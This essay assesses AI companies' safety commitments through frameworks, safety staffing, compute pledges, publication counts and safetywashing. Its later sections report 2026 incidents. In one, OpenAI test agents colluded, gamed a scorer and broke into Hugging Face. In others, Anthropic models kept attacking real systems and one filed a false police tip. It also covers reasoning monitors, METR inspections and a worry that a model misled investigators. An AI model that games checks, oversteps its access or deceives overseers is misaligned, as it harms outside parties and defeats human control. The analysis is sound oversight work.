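Anthropic and OpenAI lead both this ranking and the AI Safety Index, but the two are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the index's safety frameworks domain. The rankings differ over Google DeepMind, which is well ahead of Meta in the index but one point behind it here. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at the frameworks, while the index also covers research and other publications. Meta's framework describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen,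 while Google DeepMind's contains more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Grading the frameworks alone is useful for finding out what a company has bound itself to do, but less useful for judging how much its researchers know about safety.

### Risk culture on paper and in practice

One of the 65 criteria is risk culture, the habits that make staff notice and deal with dangers in their daily work. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower on it. The low scores show that these companies seldom write about their culture in these documents, but they aren't direct evidence that most developers fail to take safety seriously.

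At least one of the high scores seems too high, which is a good reason for caution about the low ones. Nvidia came first with 75 per cent, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with its engineers about early signs of risk. Anthropic and xAI each got 50 per cent, Anthropic for compulsory training in information security and xAI for writing in its framework that it may survey employees for their views on important future developments. Yet the reviewers for the AI Safety Index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so it is hard to believe that its risk culture was far better than at most of the other companies.

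The same problem affects the criterion for "tone from the top", which measures whether a company's leaders commit themselves to managing risk. xAI scored 50 per cent, partly for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security". Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent. Demis Hassabis has repeatedly warned about losing control of superintelligence, but his warnings did not count because they are not in the framework. The interviews in which frontier researchers described regular conversations with colleagues about the danger are better evidence of culture than these scores, even though there were only a few of them.

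Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies with good practices and short documents, and overrate those that promise a lot and don't follow through. Their example of a company that didn't follow through is also xAI. Its framework committed it to sharing safety test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. An early draft of the framework set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for hacking, and the final version, published a month after the model, no longer included them.

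The method also rewards having a procedure, even a bad one. A company that sets its danger threshold far too high can still score well for having a threshold. The scores also depend on the assessors' judgement, and SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 finished third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's involvement, and G42 makes some unusually firm promises. But a company advised by its future examiners will naturally produce the kind of document they like.

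Scores can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the pause pledge. Anthropic has since replaced that policy.

Independent auditors could make these documents much more informative, because they could compare what a company promised with what it did. Few of the frameworks provide for such audits. G42 promises an external audit every year. Anthropic's May 2025 policy called for an outside review roughly once a year of whether the company had followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures kept people safe. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero even for internal audits of how they manage AI risks.

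## How much staff, research and computing power go to safety

A handful of people can write a safety framework in a few weeks, but it costs a company much more to employ hundreds of safety researchers and give them computer chips that could be training its next product. If a company's leaders believe the danger is as grave as some of them have said, the company should be spending heavily on safety.

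Outsiders could compare capability work with safety work by the number of people who do each, the computing power and money they use, or the number of papers they publish. Only some of this information is public.

| Measure | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Approximate headcounts and job advertisements | Who works on safety, and for how much of their time |
| Computing power | Estimates of a company's total | How the company divides it between teams |
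| Money | Revenue, funding and capital spending | What the company spends on safety |
| Papers | Whatever the company chooses to publish | The rest, including much of its capability research |

*Leading AI companies*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has the best public totals for staff, revenue, funding and computing power at many frontier developers. Epoch updated its databases in November 2026. The totals don't show how much goes to safety, so that figure usually has to come from estimates or insiders.

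### Counting safety staff

In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. OpenAI had about 200 safety staff, and xAI reportedly had two or three. If these figures belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them. Olson estimated that everyone who focuses on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* relays Olson's figures.

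Mentat points out that the count leaves "safety" undefined. A researcher who studies whether models deceive people, a tester who tries to get bomb recipes out of them and a lawyer who writes the usage policy could all count as safety staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* used a much narrower definition, roughly people working full-time on technical safety research, and estimated that there were 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. The person who made these estimates based them partly on published research agendas and accepted that they could be too low for fast-growing companies.

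The share of OpenAI's staff who work on safety depends heavily on what counts as safety work. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, so 200 safety staff would be 4.4 per cent of the total. The narrower count of 15 would be 0.3 per cent, which slightly understates the share because that count dates from 2025, when OpenAI was smaller. If we instead use LinkedIn's July headcount of 10,473, 200 safety staff would be 1.9 per cent. The choice of headcount therefore changes the answer by a factor of about two, compared with about 13 for the definition of safety work. We can say with confidence only that OpenAI's specialist safety staff were probably less than a twentieth of its workforce.

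Safety workers' share of all staff is also a poor measure, because hiring salespeople lowers it even if nobody moves from safety to capability research. Epoch AI found that the share of open positions related to sales had risen from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. A better comparison would be between safety researchers and the people who make models more capable. If the second group made up a third of OpenAI's staff, which is only a guess, it had seven or eight people for each safety worker on Olson's count, and a hundred on the narrower count.

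Changes in the ratio over time may be more informative than any single ratio, if the definition of safety staff stays the same. If OpenAI reaches the 8,000 employees it planned for the end of 2026, it will need about 350 safety staff to keep their share at 4.4 per cent. It could show whether it had kept that share by publishing the number of safety staff and the job titles included.

### Money and computing power

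The companies don't appear to publish their safety budgets, but a rough calculation suggests that safety researchers' salaries are very small next to the cost of hardware. "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree" (Fortune, October 2026) reports that Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, plans up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026. If Google DeepMind employed 200 safety researchers at a cost of a million dollars each, both generous guesses, their pay would come to about 0.1 per cent of that. Much of Alphabet's spending has nothing to do with training frontier models, and the researchers would use some of the new computers. Even so, a company can hire a respectable safety team without giving up much. Computing power is scarcer, and giving more of it to one team leaves less for the others.

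A safety team's share of computing spending can also easily shrink. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year. At that rate, a team there with a fixed computing budget would lose three quarters of its share in a year.

Some safety spending doesn't go to research. A count of researchers or papers would leave out what OpenAI spends on monitoring its own agents, even though that monitoring may have done more to prevent harm in 2026 than many papers did.

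### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced "Superalignment", a team led by Sutskever and Leike that would work on aligning superintelligence. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the amount. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent a year until the last year, when the team would get most of it. The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

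Because of this last condition, a fast-growing OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still spent only a small part of its computing power on controlling superintelligence. Suppose its capacity started at the amount it had secured, *C*, and doubled every year. Over four years it would have had *C* + 2*C* + 4*C* + 8*C* = 15*C* to use. Under the most generous reading, the team would have received 0.2*C* each year, or 0.8*C* altogether, which is about 5 per cent of the total. If it had received 5 per cent of *C* each year, it would have had 0.2*C* altogether, or a little over 1 per cent of the total.

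OpenAI's Superalignment team never got anything close to 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, according to six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for more in between, but Kahn reports that senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said that the shortage of computing power prevented more ambitious work. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

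Most of these sources were anonymous, and those who worked on the team would naturally have wanted more computing power. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The best defence of the company is that 1 to 2 per cent in the first year is consistent with a plan to provide most of the computing power in the fourth. But the team never reached a fourth year, because OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, within days of its leaders' resignations, when it had about 25 people. OpenAI could still have given the remaining computing power to other people working on the same problem, but the reports don't mention this.

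The sources disagreed about what went wrong. Five said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortages had existed from the beginning. Either way, the published promise seems to have had little effect on the quarterly budget.

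OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining members within the company. Leike went to Anthropic, and by August Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said OpenAI would rely more on testing the models it was developing and would aim for "harmony of safety and capabilities". Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, defended moving the team into the main research division but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. A separate team is easy to ignore, whereas safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may be able to change how they train it. But once a company merges the two groups, outsiders can no longer ask what share of the computing power the safety team received.

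When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The remark is poor evidence about the company's research, because OpenAI at the time employed people such as Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whose work on monitoring AI systems was clearly about keeping them under control.

### What the companies publish

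In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read through the companies' websites and searched a preprint site for papers with relevant words in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They sorted the papers into 11 categories, choosing the best fit where several applied.

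Thirty-one papers were about improving human feedback, in which people or other models rate a model's answers and developers train it to give highly rated ones. Another 19 were about interpretability, ten about making models behave reliably on unusual inputs, and nine about testing for dangerous abilities. These four subjects made up 86 per cent of the total. The search found no papers on control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

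Delaney and colleagues explain this pattern by asking whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback does all three to some extent. It began as a safety technique and also made chatbots much better at answering questions. The search found one paper that built "model organisms", simple AI systems that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the problem. Companies have much less reason to do this work, because the results might frighten the public and encourage new laws. The results might also make it easier to prove negligence in court, because the company would have known that its products could be unsafe.

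Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three subjects: model organisms, the risk from many AI systems interacting (such as pricing programs that learn to collude), and "safety by design", which includes attempts to prove mathematically how a system will behave. Safety by design accounted for two papers and is the closest of the 11 categories to what Yudkowsky had wanted.

These figures are now out of date, and the predictions have been only partly right. Anthropic has continued to publish on model organisms, which Delaney and colleagues had thought possible because its researchers pioneered the method. OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents is a form of control. Even in 2024, a zero did not always mean that a company was doing nothing. Google DeepMind had already published tests of how AI systems cooperate, but the search missed them because their titles lacked the search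 terms or the first author worked elsewhere.

Safety or reliability was the subject of 16 per cent of generative AI papers by five companies and 12 per cent of those by six American universities, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 9,439 papers published between January 2020 and March 2025, and used a language model to identify those about safety or reliability. It divided credit for each paper among its authors, so OpenAI got half a paper if two of the four authors worked there.

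The share of the companies' research that is about safety may be lower than 16 per cent, because they have a commercial reason to keep capability research secret. If a company with ten safety projects and 90 capability projects published one paper on each of half the former and a fifth of the latter, 22 per cent of its papers would be about safety, but only 10 per cent of its projects. Companies also withhold some safety research, especially on defences that attackers could learn to defeat, so we can't be sure how large the error is. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. If companies are mainly withholding capability research, the share of papers about safety could rise without anyone doing more safety research.

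Strauss and colleagues were more concerned about the subjects that companies avoid. Of the corporate papers, 4 per cent dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 per cent of academic papers. Six corporate papers covered how models influence people's behaviour, and none covered addiction. Companies have the best data on how people use their products, but a study showing that a product harms people could be used against them in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues also blame belief in existential risk for drawing attention away from these harms. Readers who hold that belief may think the companies have their priorities right, but companies also have an incentive not to study whether their own products pose an existential risk. The scarcity of model organisms research in 2024 is an example.

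### Safety's share of conference papers

Safety research has grown quickly across the wider field. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), with most of the growth after 2023. Papers on AI ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, and safety papers slightly outnumbered them in 2025.

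The subjects of safety papers also changed between 2020 and 2025. The share that tried to understand how models work fell from 56 per cent to about 33 per cent. The share on attacking models, defending them, restricting what they can do or testing them for threats rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Agent foundations, the most theoretical subject, fell from 18 per cent to less than 1. These percentages can mislead because there were so few safety papers in 2020. The number of papers on agent foundations, for example, rose from six to about eight, but their share fell because nearly all the new research was about other subjects.

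Silva argues that the field has defined safety in a way that leaves out harm to Black people and other marginalised groups. Eleven per cent of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts, and none of the 2,182 safety papers names a Black community. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the paper's definitions place most research on bias under ethics. But Silva also checked the wording of the abstracts regardless of category, and only three of 254 race-focused papers described racial harm as a safety problem.

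Few safety papers at the field's main conferences are about catastrophe, although critics accuse the field of being obsessed with it. Only 28 of the safety papers in the same count, or 1.3 per cent, were about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. The true amount of research is larger, because the count leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of this work appears.

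Silva's definition of safety is narrow. Roytburg and Miller had earlier classified 1,882 of the same papers as safety research, but Silva classified only 27 per cent of those that way. Silva's method put about a third under ordinary machine learning and nearly another third under reliability, which includes work on whether an image classifier works on blurry photographs. The safety field can therefore look several times larger or smaller depending on the definition, which gives companies plenty of room to present capability research as safety research.

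### Safetywashing

People call this practice safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for a way to detect it. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, so they were not hostile to safety research. They wanted to know whether the standard tests of safety measured anything beyond a model's general ability. Their method had three steps:

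1. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and combined them into one capability score. They chose the weights so that the combined score captured as much of the variation between the models as possible, which was about 71 per cent.
2. They gave the same models a range of safety tests, and scored each test so that a higher number meant a safer model.
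3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and measured how closely the rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are *n* models without ties, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The correlation equals 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of five models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

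| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
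| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked the models' capability. A company could raise its scores on these tests by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress in safety. More capable models did worse on a few tests, because they were more likely to flatter users and had more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

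A test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that avoids misconceptions is better for its users. But the company would have made that improvement anyway to build a better product, so it isn't evidence of whether the company cares about safety. The same is true of much of the research on human feedback, the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count. Tests of whether people like a model's answers also tracked capability.

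Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research. The alignment tests they examined measure whether people like a model's answers. Theorists worry about a model that gives answers people like while pursuing some other goal, and none of those tests would detect such a model. The results are a good reason to distrust the tests, but much weaker evidence against the theory. The models they tested also date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the correlations they found may have changed.

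Some safetywashing is probably unintentional. Ren and colleagues think that people often treat research as safety research because a well-known safety team did it. They recommend that designers of safety tests report how closely scores track capability. They also want developers to claim progress in safety only when a model is safer than its capability alone would predict, which is a sensible rule that a company could follow with little effort. Warnings from a test's designers are not enough. Google DeepMind reported results from one half of a bias test as a measure of safety, although the designers had included that half only for comparison.

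### Do capability and safety advance together?

Developers can reply that safety work and capability work aren't separate, so they can't be counted separately. Some faults appear only in capable models, so safety researchers need such models to study. They can also use them as assistants. The Superalignment team, for example, had GPT-4 write explanations of what individual neurons did in the much older GPT-2. More capable models also tend to follow instructions better, as Barnett and colleagues argued about the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5. If this is right, a company that spends nearly all its resources on capability may be doing more for safety than its budget suggests.

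This is partly true. The tests that track capability show that several desirable qualities improve as models get better, but models also flatter more and know more about weapons. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that their most powerful unreleased models are also the hardest to contain. Better behaviour on each task may not reduce total harm either. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often per task as the old one but people give it a hundred times as many tasks, it will misbehave ten times as often overall.

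Researchers could test the claim about instructions by predicting which faults will become rarer in larger models, then training models of several sizes in the same way, without extra safety work. They should include faults that matter most when nobody is watching, such as cheating on a task and then hiding it. The developers would have a strong case if these faults declined steadily with model size, but a much weaker one if only the faults that annoy customers declined.

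One could test the claim about research by repeating important safety experiments on models that are a year or two old. If the results are the same, the researchers didn't need the newest model. Delaney and colleagues think this is already true of interpretability, since improving its methods doesn't require the largest models. Research on faults that have only recently appeared is more likely to need the newest models.

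A company that believes its own argument should also give its safety researchers early access to its best models and plenty of computing power to study them. OpenAI reportedly gave its Superalignment team its oldest hardware. Since OpenAI already set its computing budgets every quarter, it could publish the share that went to safety each quarter and list the projects it counted. Outsiders could then see whether safety research was growing along with capability, and judge which of the projects were really safety research.

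## What incidents, release decisions and outside inspections show

Accidents show how a company behaves after its precautions fail, which budgets and frameworks can't show. In July 2026, AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test of hacking ability and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many were working on tasks that had no solution. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This was the same kind of cheating as the fake sorting function, but it harmed another company.

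Other companies soon reported incidents too. Anthropic disclosed several between July and October. Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (CNN, August 2026), and Google confirmed that Gemini had got into three companies (The Indian Express, September 2026). According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

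OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have the four highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, so an incident doesn't by itself show that a developer is careless. The companies differ more in how they found their incidents and what they did next.

### How soon the companies noticed

The table lists the main dates in 2026. Fortune (2026) took the dates of the attack from Hugging Face, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* gives the day Anthropic told the police. The other dates come from the two companies.

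| Incident | Happened | Company noticed | Told those affected | Told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 19 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic: three break-ins | From April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: a fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic: false tip to police | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |

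OpenAI told the public two days after its alarm went off. But Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew the agents were its own.

OpenAI had also missed several warnings. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that in late May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. Security staff repaired it, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were communicating with one another again. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or realise what it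 meant.

So some people at OpenAI had seen the problem weeks before the attack, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand it. Hibbard argues that understanding matters most in those who can halt a training run. This also applies inside a company, because even widespread concern among employees helps little if a warning goes no further than the on-call staff.

Anthropic found its first three incidents because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's search through 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the search. The two victims it had managed to contact had noticed nothing. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time, so its disclosure is better evidence of good faith than OpenAI's, whose victim had already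 gone public. But the earliest of these runs was three months old, and Anthropic checked only after a rival's accident.

The first search also missed a break-in from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of runs it had overlooked, while preparing records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and reported on 9 September that it had found nothing else as serious.

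The false police tip did less damage but reflects worse on how promptly the company told those affected. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On one page, the model filled in a form, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic told the police 81 days after the event, and *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they complained about the wait. The break-in victims had heard within days of the discovery.

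Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates cases of this kind as much less severe than the break-ins, which is fair. But anyone who lets a model practise on random live pages should expect it to submit some forms. Anthropic found other cases on government websites in the same review and briefed the White House about them.

### First accounts and later ones

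Both companies' first explanations turned out to be too favorable to them. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the warnings of May and June. Two days later its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, according to Fortune (2026). The missed warnings came out in the full report on 26 August. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* about what the company had still not disclosed.

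In July Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. An outside testing partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, although the prompts told the models they had no access. The models therefore seemed to have believed that the real systems were simulated. Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

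In September Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis. It now thought its models had been reckless, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran the newest model from points in the same record, it usually kept attacking, so the stop in July may have been luck. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

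Few outsiders could have forced this correction, since Anthropic held nearly all the records. The correction also removed the company's most flattering comparison with OpenAI. Making it anyway is good evidence of honesty, but the account most people read in July, when interest was highest, was wrong.

### What they had prepared

OpenAI already had suitable monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. Before July it ran them on many of its large training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may overstate how well the earlier monitors would have worked, because OpenAI has since improved them with knowledge of what happened. Still, OpenAI did not need a scientific breakthrough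 to run its existing monitors on a dangerous test.

OpenAI also gave its agents tasks that may have had no solution. The 898 tasks in this test included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Checking which tasks had a solution would have taken work, but OpenAI could have used its own results to identify those 198 and check them first.

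Anthropic had relied largely on one precaution, setting up the test environment correctly, and neither it nor its partner had checked the internet connection carefully enough. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the test records afterwards.

Elsewhere in the company, safety and security had been taking up a great deal of time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it did before the summer:

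- In February it threw away three days of training on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards.
- In April it stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month. It found faults in more than a tenth of them, and reinstated those only after repairs.
- It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

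These measures are better evidence of concern than anything the companies did after July, because no public scandal had forced them. But Anthropic published the list on 31 August, when it badly needed to reassure people, and outsiders can do little to check it. Anthropic itself said of its security drive that "what this work missed was evaluations".

OpenAI and Anthropic shared this blind spot. Both ran hacking tests without their usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do, and Anthropic conceded that a test full of fictional targets can look low-risk. The mistake is stranger at a company whose leaders fear losing control of AI than at one that thinks of safety mainly as protecting customers. Leaders with that fear should have worried most about their strongest models running with the safeguards off and instructions to break into things.

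### What they changed, and what it cost

After the break-in, OpenAI encrypted the main model involved and blocked even its own researchers from using it. During its two-week training pause, it moved staff to security and alignment. It now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It is also training its models to stop and ask when a task turns out to be impossible.

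The most useful change may be that OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied on 27 June and the software had rated that day's alert as severe, the staff on call would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it.

Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and some were still waiting for review at the end of August. It built software that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Its outside testers must now confirm that a test is sealed and that the task can be solved. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that in October the company cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could be sure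 of controlling its agents. The cutoff makes the tests less realistic, and so less useful for predicting how a model will behave in the world.

Both companies lost mostly time, though OpenAI also had to pay for its extra monitoring. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive had asked OpenAI for much more: $100 million worth of computing power for building defences, and the details of the hack for others to study.

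OpenAI paused its largest planned training run only briefly. On 26 August it wrote that the run "remains on hold" while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It started the run, which was to produce a more powerful model, on 28 August, 39 days after it had linked its agents to the break-in. OpenAI may have had almost all the evidence it wanted by 26 August, or it may have settled for less than its statement implied. METR's inquiry had not covered the planned fixes, so it provided no outside check on the decision to start. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing what it learned in the last days before the run and which result would have kept the run on hold.

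### Models held back and models hurried out

Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. It offered the model to certain customers as a limited research preview, while its own staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic gave up the revenue from a general release and let rivals compete for customers who wanted the strongest model they could buy. But it kept much of the model's value, because a model that speeds up its owner's research is worth a lot even without customers. As more of that research becomes automated, companies will give up less by holding back a release, so the decision will be weaker evidence of how worried they are.

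The delays to Astra, which cost OpenAI several weeks on its most important product, are similar evidence.

Other companies have released models before publishing the documents that were supposed to explain their safety. xAI did so with Grok 4. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, the standard summary of a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental, though the public could use it.

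Google published the document late, but it may have finished the tests before the release. Even so, writing up finished tests takes very little work compared with training a model, and waiting for the document would delay a release by a few weeks at most. A company that won't wait a few weeks to publish a document is unlikely to wait a year for a solution to alignment. OpenAI published Astra's safety report together with the model, so a company can do this even in a close race.

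### Testing before internal use

Rules about release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI never meant to sell the model behind most of the attack, so the model would never have reached the checks that come before a sale. Limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview also did not limit the risk from the agents working inside Anthropic.

Outside testing before internal use could catch some of these dangers earlier. But OpenAI admitted for the 2026 index that it let its staff use a model widely before outside testing had ended, and no company reported completing outside testing before such use.

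The companies have a strong reason not to wait for outside inspections. Their researchers are among the heaviest users of new models, and each week without the best model delays the next one. Letting outsiders finish inspecting a model before staff start using it would therefore show that a company was willing to slow its own research for safety, and the sacrifice would grow as AI took over more of that research. Waiting might be the best single measure of how seriously a company takes the risk of losing control of its AI, since customers would gain little from it and hardly anyone outside would notice.

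The incidents also complicate the proposal because the models escaped during tests. Testing a model before staff can use it helps only if the test is secure. Anthropic now asks its partners to have each new model try to escape the test environment, under close supervision and without an internet connection, before the real tests begin. Adding these checks before the outside tests would make the wait even longer.

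### Letting inspectors in

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study its agents' behaviour while its own investigation was still going on. Three researchers spent six days on site. OpenAI had first planned for two days, but it asked them back twice and gave them much more data. They received about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

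OpenAI also set the inquiry's limits. It chose the dates covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The inquiry did not cover the agents' behaviour in training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of the company's response. It therefore provides good evidence about the agents but little about the managers. Our information about what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

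METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies and knew a harsh report might discourage others from inviting inspectors. These concerns influenced some of its wording, although it stands by its conclusions. Three people could not read all the material, so METR left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of that model had made up about 5 per cent of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

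In a further inspection, with three weeks and deep access, METR found gaps in the systems OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents ("Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems", METR, October 2026). OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra ("How we detect frontier model misalignment", OpenAI, October 2026).

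The October inspection is better evidence of OpenAI's attitude than the August one. In August the public already knew about the attack, and people across the industry were demanding details, so inviting a respected outsider was also good public relations. A company takes a greater risk when it lets experts look for weaknesses in a system nobody else can see, because it will probably end up with a list of embarrassing faults. It gains little from that list unless it wants to fix them. If it only wanted to look good, it would do better to commission a gentler review.

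OpenAI can still refuse the next request for an outside inspection, and the October dismissals, which included METR's technical contact, may have made its staff more careful about what they tell outsiders. Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's inquiry into the company's own four break-ins. The inquiry runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. But Anthropic still had a say in what the inquiry covers, whereas an airline can't choose which questions a crash investigator asks. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings.

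### Shallow concern or a hard problem?

One can read the events of 2026 as proof that the companies are not concerned enough about safety, or as the record of people who face a very hard problem and report their failures honestly. The better explanation depends on the failure.

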